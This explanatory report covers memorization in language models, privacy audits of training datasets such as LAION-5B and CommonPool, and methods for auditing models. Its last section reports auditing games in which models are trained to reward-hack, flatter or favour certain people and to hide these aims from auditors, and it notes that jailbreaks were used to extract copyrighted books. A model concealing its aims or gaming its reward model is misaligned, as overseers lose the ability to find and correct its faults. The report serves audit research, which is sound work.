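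Membership inference tests on the largest model, trained on the larger dataset, show that a single copy usually has little detectable effect. For biographies inserted once, the best of four tests had an AUC of 0.57, barely above guessing. The AUC rose to 0.69 for four copies and 0.90 for sixteen, and was perfect for 64. But models trained on the smaller dataset answered questions from three test sets more accurately when the question and answer had appeared just once in the training data than when they hadn't appeared at all.

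How much a model memorized also depended on when the texts appeared in training. Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion weights each, adding the texts during only one half or one quarter of training. The model trained on them only in the first quarter had not retained them by the end, while the model trained on them only in the last quarter memorized more than one trained on them throughout.

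Wei and colleagues therefore recommend diluting sensitive data in a larger dataset and putting it early in training. But a developer who enlarges a dataset by collecting more of the web also collects more people's details. To put sensitive text early, a developer has to know which text is sensitive, and could then often leave it out. Shilov and colleagues also point out that developers may use health records or users' conversations in training after pretraining, so some of the most sensitive material tends to arrive late. The Hubble experiments did not cover this later training.

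Averages can hide individual texts that a model retains. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, looked for such texts in Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, whose developers had deduplicated the training data and published the order in which it was used in training. They kept only passages that appeared once and that a compression program could hardly shrink, reasoning that private information is more likely to be in complex text than in simple patterns. At successive points in training, they gave the model 32 tokens of each passage and counted the edits needed to turn the 64 tokens it produced into the passage's actual next 64.

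Most passages were never memorized. Those that were did not gradually fade, even though the model was never trained on them again. Some seemed forgotten at first, because the model's output needed more than 50 edits to match the original. Later it needed fewer than ten. Duan and colleagues could also recover such passages by making 200 copies of a model, adding slight random noise to the weights of each and keeping the best result. This worked for passages that reappeared later in ordinary training, but not for passages that the model had not memorized or had not yet been trained on. Sampling the unaltered model 200 times at each of four levels of randomness did not recover the seemingly forgotten passages.

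An auditor who only prompts a model could therefore conclude that it has lost a passage that someone with the weights can still recover. The model assigned noticeably higher probabilities to the hidden passages than to the others, so an auditor who can read those probabilities has a simpler way to find them.

How far this applies to private information is less clear. Duan and colleagues agree that repeated text makes up most of what the models memorized. Two of their example passages, an automatic reply from an online help channel and a blog's disclaimer, are stock wording that probably exists elsewhere in slightly different versions. They counted a passage as repeated only if it shared 30 consecutive tokens with another, which can miss near-duplicates. Some of their "single" passages may therefore be cases of mosaic memory.

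The persistence that Duan and colleagues saw and the forgetting in Hubble can both be right. Only a small minority of the passages that Duan and colleagues followed persisted. In Hubble, Wei and colleagues report averages over all the texts they inserted, and a few persistent texts would barely change the average.

### Short details on many pages

A phone number on a hundred otherwise different pages is too short for exact matching to remove, and near-duplicate matching does no better. Suppose that the pages have 500 words each and give a woman's name and number in the same eight-word line. Of the 496 five-word sequences on each page, the line supplies only four, so the similarity of any two pages is

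J = 4 / (496 + 496 − 4) ≈ 0.004

while the usual thresholds are 0.7 or 0.8. The program keeps all hundred pages, and the model sees the number a hundred times. Developers cannot solve this by lowering the exact-match threshold to the length of a phone number, because ordinary phrases of that length recur everywhere.

The mosaic memory experiments measured memory of a passage's exact wording, and paraphrases added little to it. That doesn't show that a number is safe if each page words the sentence around it differently. Wei and colleagues tested whether a model could supply a fact about a person. Their artificial biographies gave each person nine details, such as a birthplace, university, e-mail address and identifier code. For two of the models, they replaced identical copies of each biography with several versions reworded by another language model.

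These models still revealed the details, even in reply to questions worded unlike anything in the training data. When the attacker knew only a name, the larger model was more accurate when trained on rewritten biographies than on identical copies, provided the biography had appeared often enough. Varied wording seems to make a fact easier to retrieve, perhaps because the model links it to the person rather than to one sentence. This is a problem for deduplication, since a person's details are likely to spread across the web in varied wording.

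Wei and colleagues did not test phone numbers, so their result may not fully apply to them. They found that models memorize e-mail addresses, identifier codes and occupations differently from other details, and that a model can retain one fact from a page and lose another. Leakage also depends heavily on what the attacker knows. When the training data contained 16 copies of a biography, an attacker who had the text preceding each detail could recover nearly all of them, but an attacker who had only the name recovered far fewer.

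A model can even leak a personal detail that was never written in its training data. In one test, Wei and colleagues described a person's character and interests and asked the model to choose that person's username from ten. The model had trained on the person's chats but not on the description. For chats that appeared 64 times in the training data, the best result was 34% correct, compared with 10% for random guessing.

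Because the problem is what the text contains, a developer needs a tool that searches for personal details. Programs that find and mask names and numbers exist, but Shilov and colleagues describe them as imperfect because whether something is private depends on context. Removing a detail after training is even harder. Wei and colleagues tried three unlearning methods on their largest model, and all three also damaged similar texts that the model was supposed to keep.

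### What the deletions reveal

Deduplication itself can also reveal whether a record was in the training data, because the presence of one record affects which others the program keeps. Debenedetti and colleagues showed this in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023).

The clustering rule that Lee and colleagues used for near-duplicates could let an outsider find out whether a certain document is in a dataset. The outsider could publish many pages that each resemble the document but not one another, and wait for the developer to collect them. If the document is absent, the program finds no duplicates and keeps all the pages. If the document is present, it links the pages into one cluster, and the program deletes all but one member. The outsider can then infer whether the document was in the dataset by testing the finished model only for the pages he wrote.

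The attack is difficult because the outsider must already know roughly what the document says and must get the pages into the dataset before training. He also needs many of them, since membership inference works poorly on text that appears once. He learns only that the document was in the dataset, but that can be sensitive if, for instance, the dataset consists of one clinic's patient files.

The same effect undermines differential privacy. If a single record causes the deletion of many others, its total influence on the model can exceed the guaranteed limit. Developers who combine deduplication with differential privacy therefore have to account for the deletions when they calculate that limit.

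### Books from commercial systems

The experiments so far used research models. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover thirteen books from four commercial systems. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost word for word and in the right order. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* the results were:

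| System | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | no |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | no |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | yes |

The researchers also recovered more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Small percentages can still mean a lot of text. The 4% recovered from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200 words, and the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok 3 was about 3,700. The computing cost for the Harry Potter book ranged from about $1.40 with GPT-4.1 to $120 with Claude.

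Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each of the four systems and mostly report the run that recovered the most, so the table does not rank the systems. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, so it may have memorized more than the researchers recovered. Most of the runs recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the researchers had mainly picked books that another model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorized. They recovered nothing from any system for *The Duchess War*, one of the thirteen books. They also recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, after all four systems were trained, which they had included as a check on the method.

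Ahmed and colleagues told the four developers about the results in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The method still worked on some of the systems at that point. These percentages may not apply to the newer models that all four developers have since released.

The results show that memorization persists in commercial products, but they do not test deduplication. The developers have not fully disclosed how they deduplicate. Ahmed and colleagues could not see the training data, but infer that it included the books because a model could not produce thousands of matching words by chance. A dataset probably contains a famous novel in several editions and file formats, as well as long quotations from it, so many near-duplicates could survive careful deduplication. A developer may also have deduplicated lightly or kept certain books on purpose. To tell these explanations apart,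 someone would have to train the same model with and without the duplicates.

There is some evidence that fame affects memorization mainly by increasing the number of copies in the training data. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and little-read books equally often, their smaller models memorized both about equally well, while the larger ones memorized the passages from popular books slightly better.

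### How common is memorization?

Ahmed and colleagues say it is widely believed that language models memorize little of their training data. Much of the evidence above supports this belief. Most of the passages that Duan and colleagues followed were never memorized, and most of what the models did memorize was repeated text. In Hubble, tests for text that appeared once did little better than guessing, and most attempts to extract books recovered little. If memorization is rare and concentrated in repeated text, deduplication removes most of the problem. The belief has also mattered in court. In two US copyright cases, the judges noted that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their works.

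A small share of a very large dataset can still be a lot of text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens. A model that memorized only one in 100,000 of those tokens would have memorized 150 million, or about 1,500 novels. In a September note, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) distinguishes the share of data memorized from the total amount. Cooper, who also worked on extracting books from commercial systems, considers it well established that some models memorize enormous amounts of copyrighted material "in raw, not relative, numbers".

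In most of the note, however, Cooper warns against exaggerating how much models can reproduce. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* claims that fine-tuned commercial models can reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. To get that figure, the researchers gave a model detailed summaries of a book's passages, collected 100 outputs for each and counted every run of five words that matched the book anywhere. Cooper objects that five-word phrases often match by chance and that the summaries had already supplied many of the words. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the paper reports that the model reproduced 20–51% of the book without a single matching run of more than 20 words from the summarized passage. The paper also doesn't test the same method on books published after the models were trained, which is the obvious check.

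Cooper defends a standard that counts a match as extraction only if it runs to at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Estimates of how common memorization is differ partly because researchers choose different measures. In Hubble, the model gave measurably higher probabilities to Wikipedia passages that had appeared four times in the training data, but it began to reproduce them word for word only after they had appeared 16 times.

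The 50-token minimum suits a copyright claim about a novel, where a false accusation does serious harm and there is plenty of text to compare, but it doesn't work for privacy. A phone number or a diagnosis is never that long, so a count of long matches will miss every such leak. For short details, researchers need other evidence, such as Hubble's comparison between biographies randomly included in the training data and those randomly left out.

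## What privacy faults do audits of data and models find?

Auditors can search a dataset for private material, or they can test a trained model for signs that it memorized any. Searching the data can reveal items, such as a scanned passport, that no model has ever reproduced. Outsiders often have to test the model instead, because many developers do not disclose their training data.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

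LAION-5B is a list of more than 5 billion links to web images, each with a caption. LAION, a German non-profit, published it in 2022, and developers trained Stable Diffusion and other popular image generators on parts of it. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) searched the list for child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

US law does not allow most institutions to view child sexual abuse images, even to confirm what they are, so Thiel's team at Stanford University relied on fingerprints. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool, computes a fingerprint that changes little when someone resizes a picture, and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), the team went through more than 32 million entries and scanned the images that LAION's safety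 classifier had tagged "unsafe". It sent the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff can lawfully view and verify them.

Fingerprint matching finds only images already on a list. To find others, the team used sets of numbers that describe each image's content and are similar for similar images. It started from confirmed images and looked up the closest entries in the dataset. This produced many new candidates, which outside organizations verified.

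404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reports 3,226 suspected instances of this material, of which outsiders had validated 1,008. Thiel's report calls this "a significant undercount" because the lists of known images were incomplete, many links no longer worked, and the classifier missed some unsafe images.

Earlier, after a public complaint about one entry, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset, wrote that people had spent a lot of time looking for abuse material in it without finding any. They may not have had a list of known images to compare with those in the dataset.

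LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December 2023 and released a revised version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) reports that it compared fingerprints of the images with about 16 million supplied by the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with a list from Thiel. It removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford study. It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported for exposing children's private details, although it could confirm only some of them. A broader filter, which combined the classifier's score with suspicious words in the caption, removed about 65 million more entries.

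LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of links to abuse images, since many of the links were probably dead. But the bound covers only images its partners already knew about. LAION also used a type of fingerprint that changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it would have missed a resized copy of a known image unless that copy was also listed. The broader filter probably removed some unlisted images, but the account doesn't include a count.

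### Identity documents in CommonPool

DataComp CommonPool is a later dataset of the same kind, with 12.8 billion images and captions. Its makers had filtered out sexual and toxic material and supplied a tool that blurs faces. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined how much personal information remained. In April 2025 they downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million entries, or 0.1% of the dataset. About a fifth of the image links no longer worked.

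Hong and colleagues first ran software that reads the text inside images. They then searched that text and the captions using keywords and Presidio, a Microsoft program that looks for names, card numbers and other personal details. Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million captions and government identity numbers in about 4,100. Many of these were false alarms, because the program labelled random strings of digits as identity or account numbers. The researchers therefore counted only what they had confirmed by eye.

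The auditors found images of credit cards with the holder's name and security code, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates. One picture showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and medical condition. Some image files also contained information that was not visible in the picture. Cameras can store where a photograph was taken in the image file, and about 102,000 images in the sample had these location tags. In a subsample of 5,000 of them, 28.6% of the tags gave a precise position.

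Hong and colleagues estimated the number of résumés in the whole dataset from a sample of one thousandth of it. A keyword search of the sample produced 3,634 images that they could download. They discarded illegible and obviously fake documents, which left 805. They then looked for each person online and kept a résumé only if a public profile or news article matched it on at least three points, such as job title, city and graduation year, which left 168. The best estimate for the whole dataset is therefore about 168,000, with a margin of error from 136,000 to 200,000. Some of the résumés disclosed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

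Hong and colleagues also tested the blurring tool by running a second face detector on 100,000 random images. They found 854 images with human faces where the original detector had marked none. At that rate, the full dataset has at least 100 million images with unblurred faces. Most of these faces are tiny and would be hard to identify, but some are clear. Of the 854 images, 48 show children.

These counts are minimums because the text searches were mostly in English and real résumés did not count without a matching profile. Hong and colleagues found passports and credit cards in the dataset but give no total for either.

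### Why deduplication would not have helped

CommonPool still contained the passports and résumés after its makers had deduplicated its links and captions. Deduplication keeps one copy of each item, and it can miss extra copies. A program that compares only links, for example, treats the same picture at two addresses as two items, and 20 of the 168 résumés were on more than one image-hosting site.

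Comparing the images themselves would catch those copies and reduce the repetition of identical abuse images, which Thiel's report warns reinforces a model's picture of particular victims. But the last copy still shows a real child and is still unlawful to hold, and someone has to recognize it as abuse material before it can be removed.

Outsiders could conduct both audits only because the makers had published their datasets. Hong and colleagues could not tell whether any popular commercial model had trained on CommonPool, since companies often don't disclose their data. In October 2023, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* by Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues scored ten developers on what they made public. The developers averaged 20% on the questions about training data, and four scored zero. Outsiders can't run PhotoDNA on images that a company hasn't released. The known faults are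 therefore concentrated in open datasets, which is little evidence about whether closed ones are cleaner. Hong and colleagues worry that audits like theirs could make developers still more secretive.

### Canaries

A canary is an artificial text that someone puts into training data on purpose, to measure later whether the model memorized it. *The Secret Sharer* (2019), by Carlini, Liu and colleagues, introduced the standard way to score one. A developer picks a random nine-digit number and adds a sentence such as "The access code is 281 650 174" to the data. After training, she compares the model's probability for that number with its probability for every other nine-digit number in the same sentence, and notes where the canary ranks. The score, called exposure, is

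exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the canary)

With a billion possible numbers, a canary that ranks first has an exposure of about 30, and one that ranks thousandth about 20. If the model had never seen the canary, every rank would be equally likely, and the chance of ranking thousandth or better would be one in a million. A high exposure is therefore strong evidence of memorization, even if the model would rarely produce the number in ordinary use. In practice, the developer scores a sample of the alternatives and estimates the rank from that.

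Carlini, Liu and colleagues applied the method to Smart Compose, a Gmail feature that Google trained on users' e-mail to suggest how to finish a sentence. Other researchers also used canaries, in the form of copyright traps and artificial biographies, to study near-duplicates and rare texts.

Canaries work well for short secrets, but they measure a model's general tendency to memorize and can't show whether it memorized a particular person's real number. The auditor also has to get the canary into the data before training begins, which is easy for a developer, but an outsider has to publish it somewhere and hope the developer collects it.

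### Comparing a text with others like it

Auditors use membership inference to judge whether a real text was in the training data. A high probability from the model is poor evidence on its own, because a capable model also gives high probabilities to predictable text it has never seen. Kandpal and colleagues tried adjusted scores that reduce this problem, but these were weak at detecting text that occurred only once in the data.

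Researchers have also tested such methods on badly chosen examples. Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, cites work showing that the seen and unseen texts in common test collections differ in ways besides whether the model was trained on them. If all the seen texts are from 2022 and all the unseen ones from 2024, for instance, a method can succeed by detecting the year.

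*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) shows how an earlier test for memorization can mislead. The test searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a given sentence, and counts success as a sign of memorization. Using this test, the researchers got Llama 2 13B to produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also got it to produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained. Since the test can succeed on a sentence the model couldn't have memorized, it can't show that the model memorized Gretzky's line, though the model may well have done so.

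Their remedy is a matched comparison. The auditor collects control texts that resemble the suspected text in source, format and length, but which the model cannot have seen, usually because people wrote them after its training ended. She scores all of them in exactly the same way, for instance by giving the model the opening of each text and computing the probability it assigns to the real ending. For a suspected text s and N controls, the result is

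p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

Suppose there are 999 controls and one scores at least as high as the suspected text. Then p = (1 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.002. If the model had never seen the suspected text, that text would be another draw from the same pool as the controls, equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, so its chance of coming first or second would be 2 in 1,000. The auditor can therefore conclude that the model probably saw the text and memorized it.

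The auditor has to choose in advance how small p must be. At a limit of 1%, the text must score higher than the tenth-best of the 999 controls. With only 999 controls, p can't fall below 1/1000, even if the suspected text outscores them all. The error rate applies to each text separately, so an auditor who tests 5,000 unseen texts at the 1% limit should expect about 50 false alarms.

Cooper and colleagues tried this on OLMo 2 32B, whose developers have published its training data. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries of 2021 to 2023, which were in that data, and 5,000 from entries of 2024, which were too late to be. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether its most likely continuation matched the real one exactly:

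| Length of the ending | Seen passages reproduced | Rate for unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The model reproduced 10-token endings for 7.54% of the passages it had seen in training, and did so about 24% as often for unseen passages. Prediction alone could therefore explain about a quarter of the 7.54%, but a researcher who tested only seen passages would have attributed all of it to memorization. The problem nearly disappears with 50-token endings, where the model matched only one supposedly unseen passage, which turned out to have been in the training data.

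This gives experimental support to the 50-token minimum that Cooper defends for copyright claims. Auditors can still test shorter texts that are hard to guess, such as a random nine-digit number, but ten tokens of encyclopaedia prose are often easy to guess. An auditor could compare a suspected phone number with random numbers in the same sentence, much as a developer does with a canary.

A matched comparison is reliable only if the controls closely resemble the texts being tested. In the Wikipedia test, the two groups came from different years, the same weakness critics found in older test collections. If entries from 2024 are harder to predict because they cover newer events, some of the difference between the groups is not due to memorization. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that auditors can only do their best to match the texts. Some texts have no close match. For example, there are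 no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as controls, so an auditor would have to use other mysteries and say so.

### Can a model complete text that it never saw?

Liu and his co-authors argue that a model can reproduce a text word for word even when, by the usual definitions, the text was not in its training data. They trained a model, listed the texts it could complete exactly, deleted those texts from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete up to 40% of the deleted texts. When they also deleted every passage that shared short runs of tokens with those texts, the share fell to about 1%.

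In a second experiment, researchers took a news report that an existing model had not seen and made scrambled versions of it, for example by randomly changing the case of letters and replacing some tokens with nonsense. None of the versions shared even a short run of tokens with the original. After brief further training on these versions, the model completed the original word for word.

A developer could truthfully say that a search of its data did not find someone's article, even though its model can reproduce it. And a person who gets their own text back from a model has not strictly proved that the developer used that exact text.

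Cooper and colleagues reply that near-duplicates should count as part of the training data, because a model trained on a slightly altered copy has in effect seen the text. On this view, many of the texts that Liu's team treated as unseen were in the training data. They also object to concluding that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization. How well a test supports a claim depends on its method and controls, so the failure of one method does not discredit another that compares a text with properly matched controls.

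The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. Liu and his co-authors attribute the deletion results to hidden near-duplicates or ordinary prediction, and they still regard an exact completion as strong evidence that the text was in the data. The fall from 40% to 1% under the stricter filter fits the near-duplicate explanation, as do Shilov and colleagues' findings on how much near-duplicates add to memorization. The second experiment is harder to dismiss, because a rule that allows only a few changed tokens would not recognize the scrambled versions as copies. But someone had to disguise the text deliberately, so the experiment is mainly a warning about dishonest developers.

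### Testing a differential privacy claim

Differential privacy, the limit on any one record's influence, has an exact definition. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one has an extra record. Training involves chance, so each dataset could produce many different models. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results and whichever of the two datasets has the extra record,

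P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets how strong the protection is. If ε is 0.1, adding one record can make any result at most about 1.11 times as likely. The factor is 2.7 if ε is 1 and almost 3,000 if ε is 8. The term δ (delta) is a very small allowance for cases where the limit fails. To meet the limit, the training software usually caps each record's influence on every weight update and then adds random noise.

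The guarantee rests on a proof, and the proof holds only if the software does what it assumes. An auditor can test this by experiment. She picks one canary and trains many models with it and many without. She then applies a membership test to every model and records how often it correctly reports the canary (true positives) and how often it does so for models that never saw it (false positives). "The test reports the canary" is one possible set of results, so the definition applies to it:

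true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ

Suppose the true positive rate is 10% and the false positive rate is 1%. Ignoring δ and sampling error, e^ε must be at least 10, so ε is at least ln 10, or about 2.3. A developer who claimed an ε of 1 would be wrong, because that would cap the true positive rate at 2.7%.

Sampling error is a serious obstacle in practice. If the auditor trained 100 models of each kind, she would see ten true positives and one false positive. The 95% confidence intervals would include a true positive rate as low as 4.9% and a false positive rate as high as 5.4%, so the results would be consistent with any ε. With 10,000 models of each kind and the same rates, she could conclude that ε is at least about 2.

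In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr and colleagues used this method to audit the published code for a new private training technique, and caught an error. The technique's inventors had claimed an ε of 0.21 for a model that recognizes handwritten digits. Tramèr and colleagues trained 100,000 models with one specially chosen image and 100,000 without it. Their test for whether a model had been trained on the image had a true positive rate of 4.92% and a false positive rate of 0.17%. At that false positive rate, an ε of 0.21 would allow a true positive rate of only about 0.2%.

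Even after a very cautious allowance for sampling error, ε was at least 2.79. The code had underestimated how much one image could influence the model, so it added too little noise. Users of the method would not have had the protection they expected, even if its mathematics was sound.

Training a large language model 200,000 times is infeasible. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes an audit that needs only one run. The auditor prepares many canaries, tosses a coin to decide whether to include each one in the data, and trains the model. She then uses the test to guess the result of each toss and counts the correct guesses. This tends to give a lower minimum for ε than an audit with thousands of runs, so it can miss an error that the larger audit would reveal.

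### When an audit finds nothing

An audit of this kind can prove that a claimed ε is too low, but not that it is right. Even if the test in the example above had found the canary no more often than chance, a better test or a different canary might have exposed a fault. Establishing an upper limit on ε requires both a proof and correct code.

A model may also have memorized a text that fails a matched comparison, because another prompt or another way of scoring might reveal it. Cooper and colleagues therefore use their test either to claim memorization or to make no claim.

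A test of Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in its training data, shows how much an auditor can miss. The researchers used a later book by the same author as the control. They divided both books into overlapping passages, gave the model 50 tokens at a time and computed the probability of the next 50. For 68.5% of the novel, that probability was higher than for anything in the control. Yet an auditor who only collected the model's output, with as many as 100,000 attempts at each passage, could expect to recover just 12.3% of the novel word for word. Some of the remaining passages were so improbable that producing them would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts.

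Those passages are unlikely to turn up in a conversation. They still matter to an auditor who wants to know whether a developer used a certain text, but she can detect them only if she can read the model's probabilities, and many commercial systems show only the output. Even with the probabilities, she may find little sign of a text that was used. Llama's training data also included the novel *Killer Instinct*, but only one passage from it scored above its control. Cooper and colleagues found effectively no evidence that the model had memorized the book, but they could not rule out that it had.

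## Can auditors find a fault that a model was trained to hide?

When an audit of a real model finds nothing, the model may be sound or the auditor may have missed a fault, and usually nobody knows which. An auditing game removes this uncertainty. One team trains a fault into a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Because the first team knows the answer, it can count how often the auditors succeed. The fault is typically a habit or an aim, such as flattering the user or favouring one country's interests. The team usually also trains the model not to admit to the fault, because otherwise auditors might find it just by asking.

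### One fault, four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed these games as a way to test audits and ran one with four teams of researchers. The planted fault was a form of reward hacking. Developers often train a language model using a second program, a reward model, which scores answers roughly as a human judge would. The reward model makes mistakes, and the language model can learn to earn high scores by exploiting them instead of giving answers that people want. Marks and colleagues trained a model on documents about such a fault, then trained it to keep its aim secret.

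*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) later used the same approach. Its instructions for generating such documents include a sample about an invented Oxford study, which found that reward models across the industry favoured behaviour that users disliked. According to the sample, language models therefore put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, and they never mentioned the reward model when asked about such habits.

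Three of the four teams found the hidden aim, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. This shows that auditors can uncover an aim that a model was trained to conceal, but not how often they would. Even if the teams were a random sample of auditors, three successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The game also included only one model with one fault. Because teams differ in skill and there were so few of them, it is hard to separate the effect of a tool from the effect of the people using it.

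The game also provides little evidence about false alarms. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that Marks and colleagues did not include harmless models designed to look suspicious. Without them, an auditor who suspects every model faces no penalty. The same team also cannot be tested fairly on the same game twice, because it already knows the answer.

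### AI systems as auditors

An AI agent can audit the same model as often as researchers like, because it starts each run with no memory of the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced three such agents. The first, an investigator, could question the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which translate parts of a model's internal activity into terms people can read. In one run, the agent suspected from the output of one such tool that a model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by testing the model.

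The investigator solved the Marks game in 13% of its runs. It tended to fix on an early guess and stop considering others. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because Anthropic had also used this game while developing the investigator. The investigator sometimes lost track of a long investigation in a way a person wouldn't, so its results are an imperfect guide to what would help human auditors.

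Anthropic's second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher has named. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model without being told what to look for. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but only by producing many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read.

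AuditBench provides a much larger set of faults, with 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that each have one of 14 planted behaviours. Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents that described it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, at that stage, the models trained on conversations confessed on about 9% of test prompts and those trained on documents on about 51%.

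The researchers then collected confessions, had another model rewrite them to remove the admission, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. Half of the models received stronger training that also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write. This training brought the confession rates down to about 1% and 2%, but the models still showed the planted behaviour.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and ended each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if a separate model judged that any of the ten was right. This standard is lenient, because the agent could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed.

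With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It did well on behaviours that show in most conversations, such as flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond with the user. It did much worse on behaviours that appear only in certain situations, although the right tool could make a large difference:

| Planted behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with an added tool |
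|---|---|---|
| Withholds information that could help someone harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 (Petri) |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 (Petri) |
| Criticizes AI regulation when specific laws come up | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16 (text completion) |
| Gives only praise to Anthropic researchers | rarely | 15 of 16 (user sampling) |

The last two rows are for models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training. Petri is Anthropic's automated red-teaming program, and here the agent could read summaries of its conversations with the model. In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes what a user might say next. The model that praised Anthropic researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated them with how it treated people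 from other companies.

How a model acquired its fault and learned to conceal it affected the agent's success as much as the fault itself did. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, but in 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment training. On those harder models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone, and nine of the twelve lowered it.

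### Does an auditor need to see inside the model?

A year before Marks and colleagues published their game, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, an auditor can also fine-tune the model and read its weights and internal activity. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code, documentation and results of the developer's tests.

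The main argument against black-box testing, in which auditors see only a model's inputs and outputs, is that a model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and may never find the rare input that triggers a fault. The tests can also mislead, because a developer who knows them can train the model to pass without removing the underlying flaw. Even when a test finds a fault, auditors learn little about its cause, which makes it harder to repair.

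Evidence from inside a model could in principle support a stronger conclusion than its outputs can. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may tailor its opinions to a user's politics. An auditor with black-box access can only look for conversations in which this happens, while one with white-box access can check whether the model's internal activity differs between conservative and liberal users. If no classifier could use that activity to distinguish the two groups, the model would be unlikely to treat them differently. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

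*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box tests as the necessary minimum because they measure how the system behaves in practice, work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. The paper disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than the titles suggest. They also want auditors to query the system, and the paper does not settle when auditors need more than black-box tests.

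The Marks game gives Casper and colleagues some support. When Anthropic's investigator played it, the keys to winning were interpretability tools, which need white-box access, and a search of the training data, which needs outside-the-box access. The concealment training in AuditBench also supports their warning about misleading tests. It removed nearly all the confessions but left the faults in place, so an auditor who relied on direct questions would have concluded that the models had improved.

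On the value of white-box tools, however, AuditBench gives a less favourable result. Over all 56 models, the success rates for some of the tools were:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | black-box | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a second model writing the prompts | black-box | 53.2% |
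| Prefilling, with a second model writing the prompts | black-box | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri | black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | white-box | 22.3% |

Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. Steering adds a pattern to the model's internal activity, here one meant to make the model more honest. Steering lowered the success rate because the steered models often produced false confessions, and the agent followed these false leads. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by between three and four points on those with the stronger concealment training.

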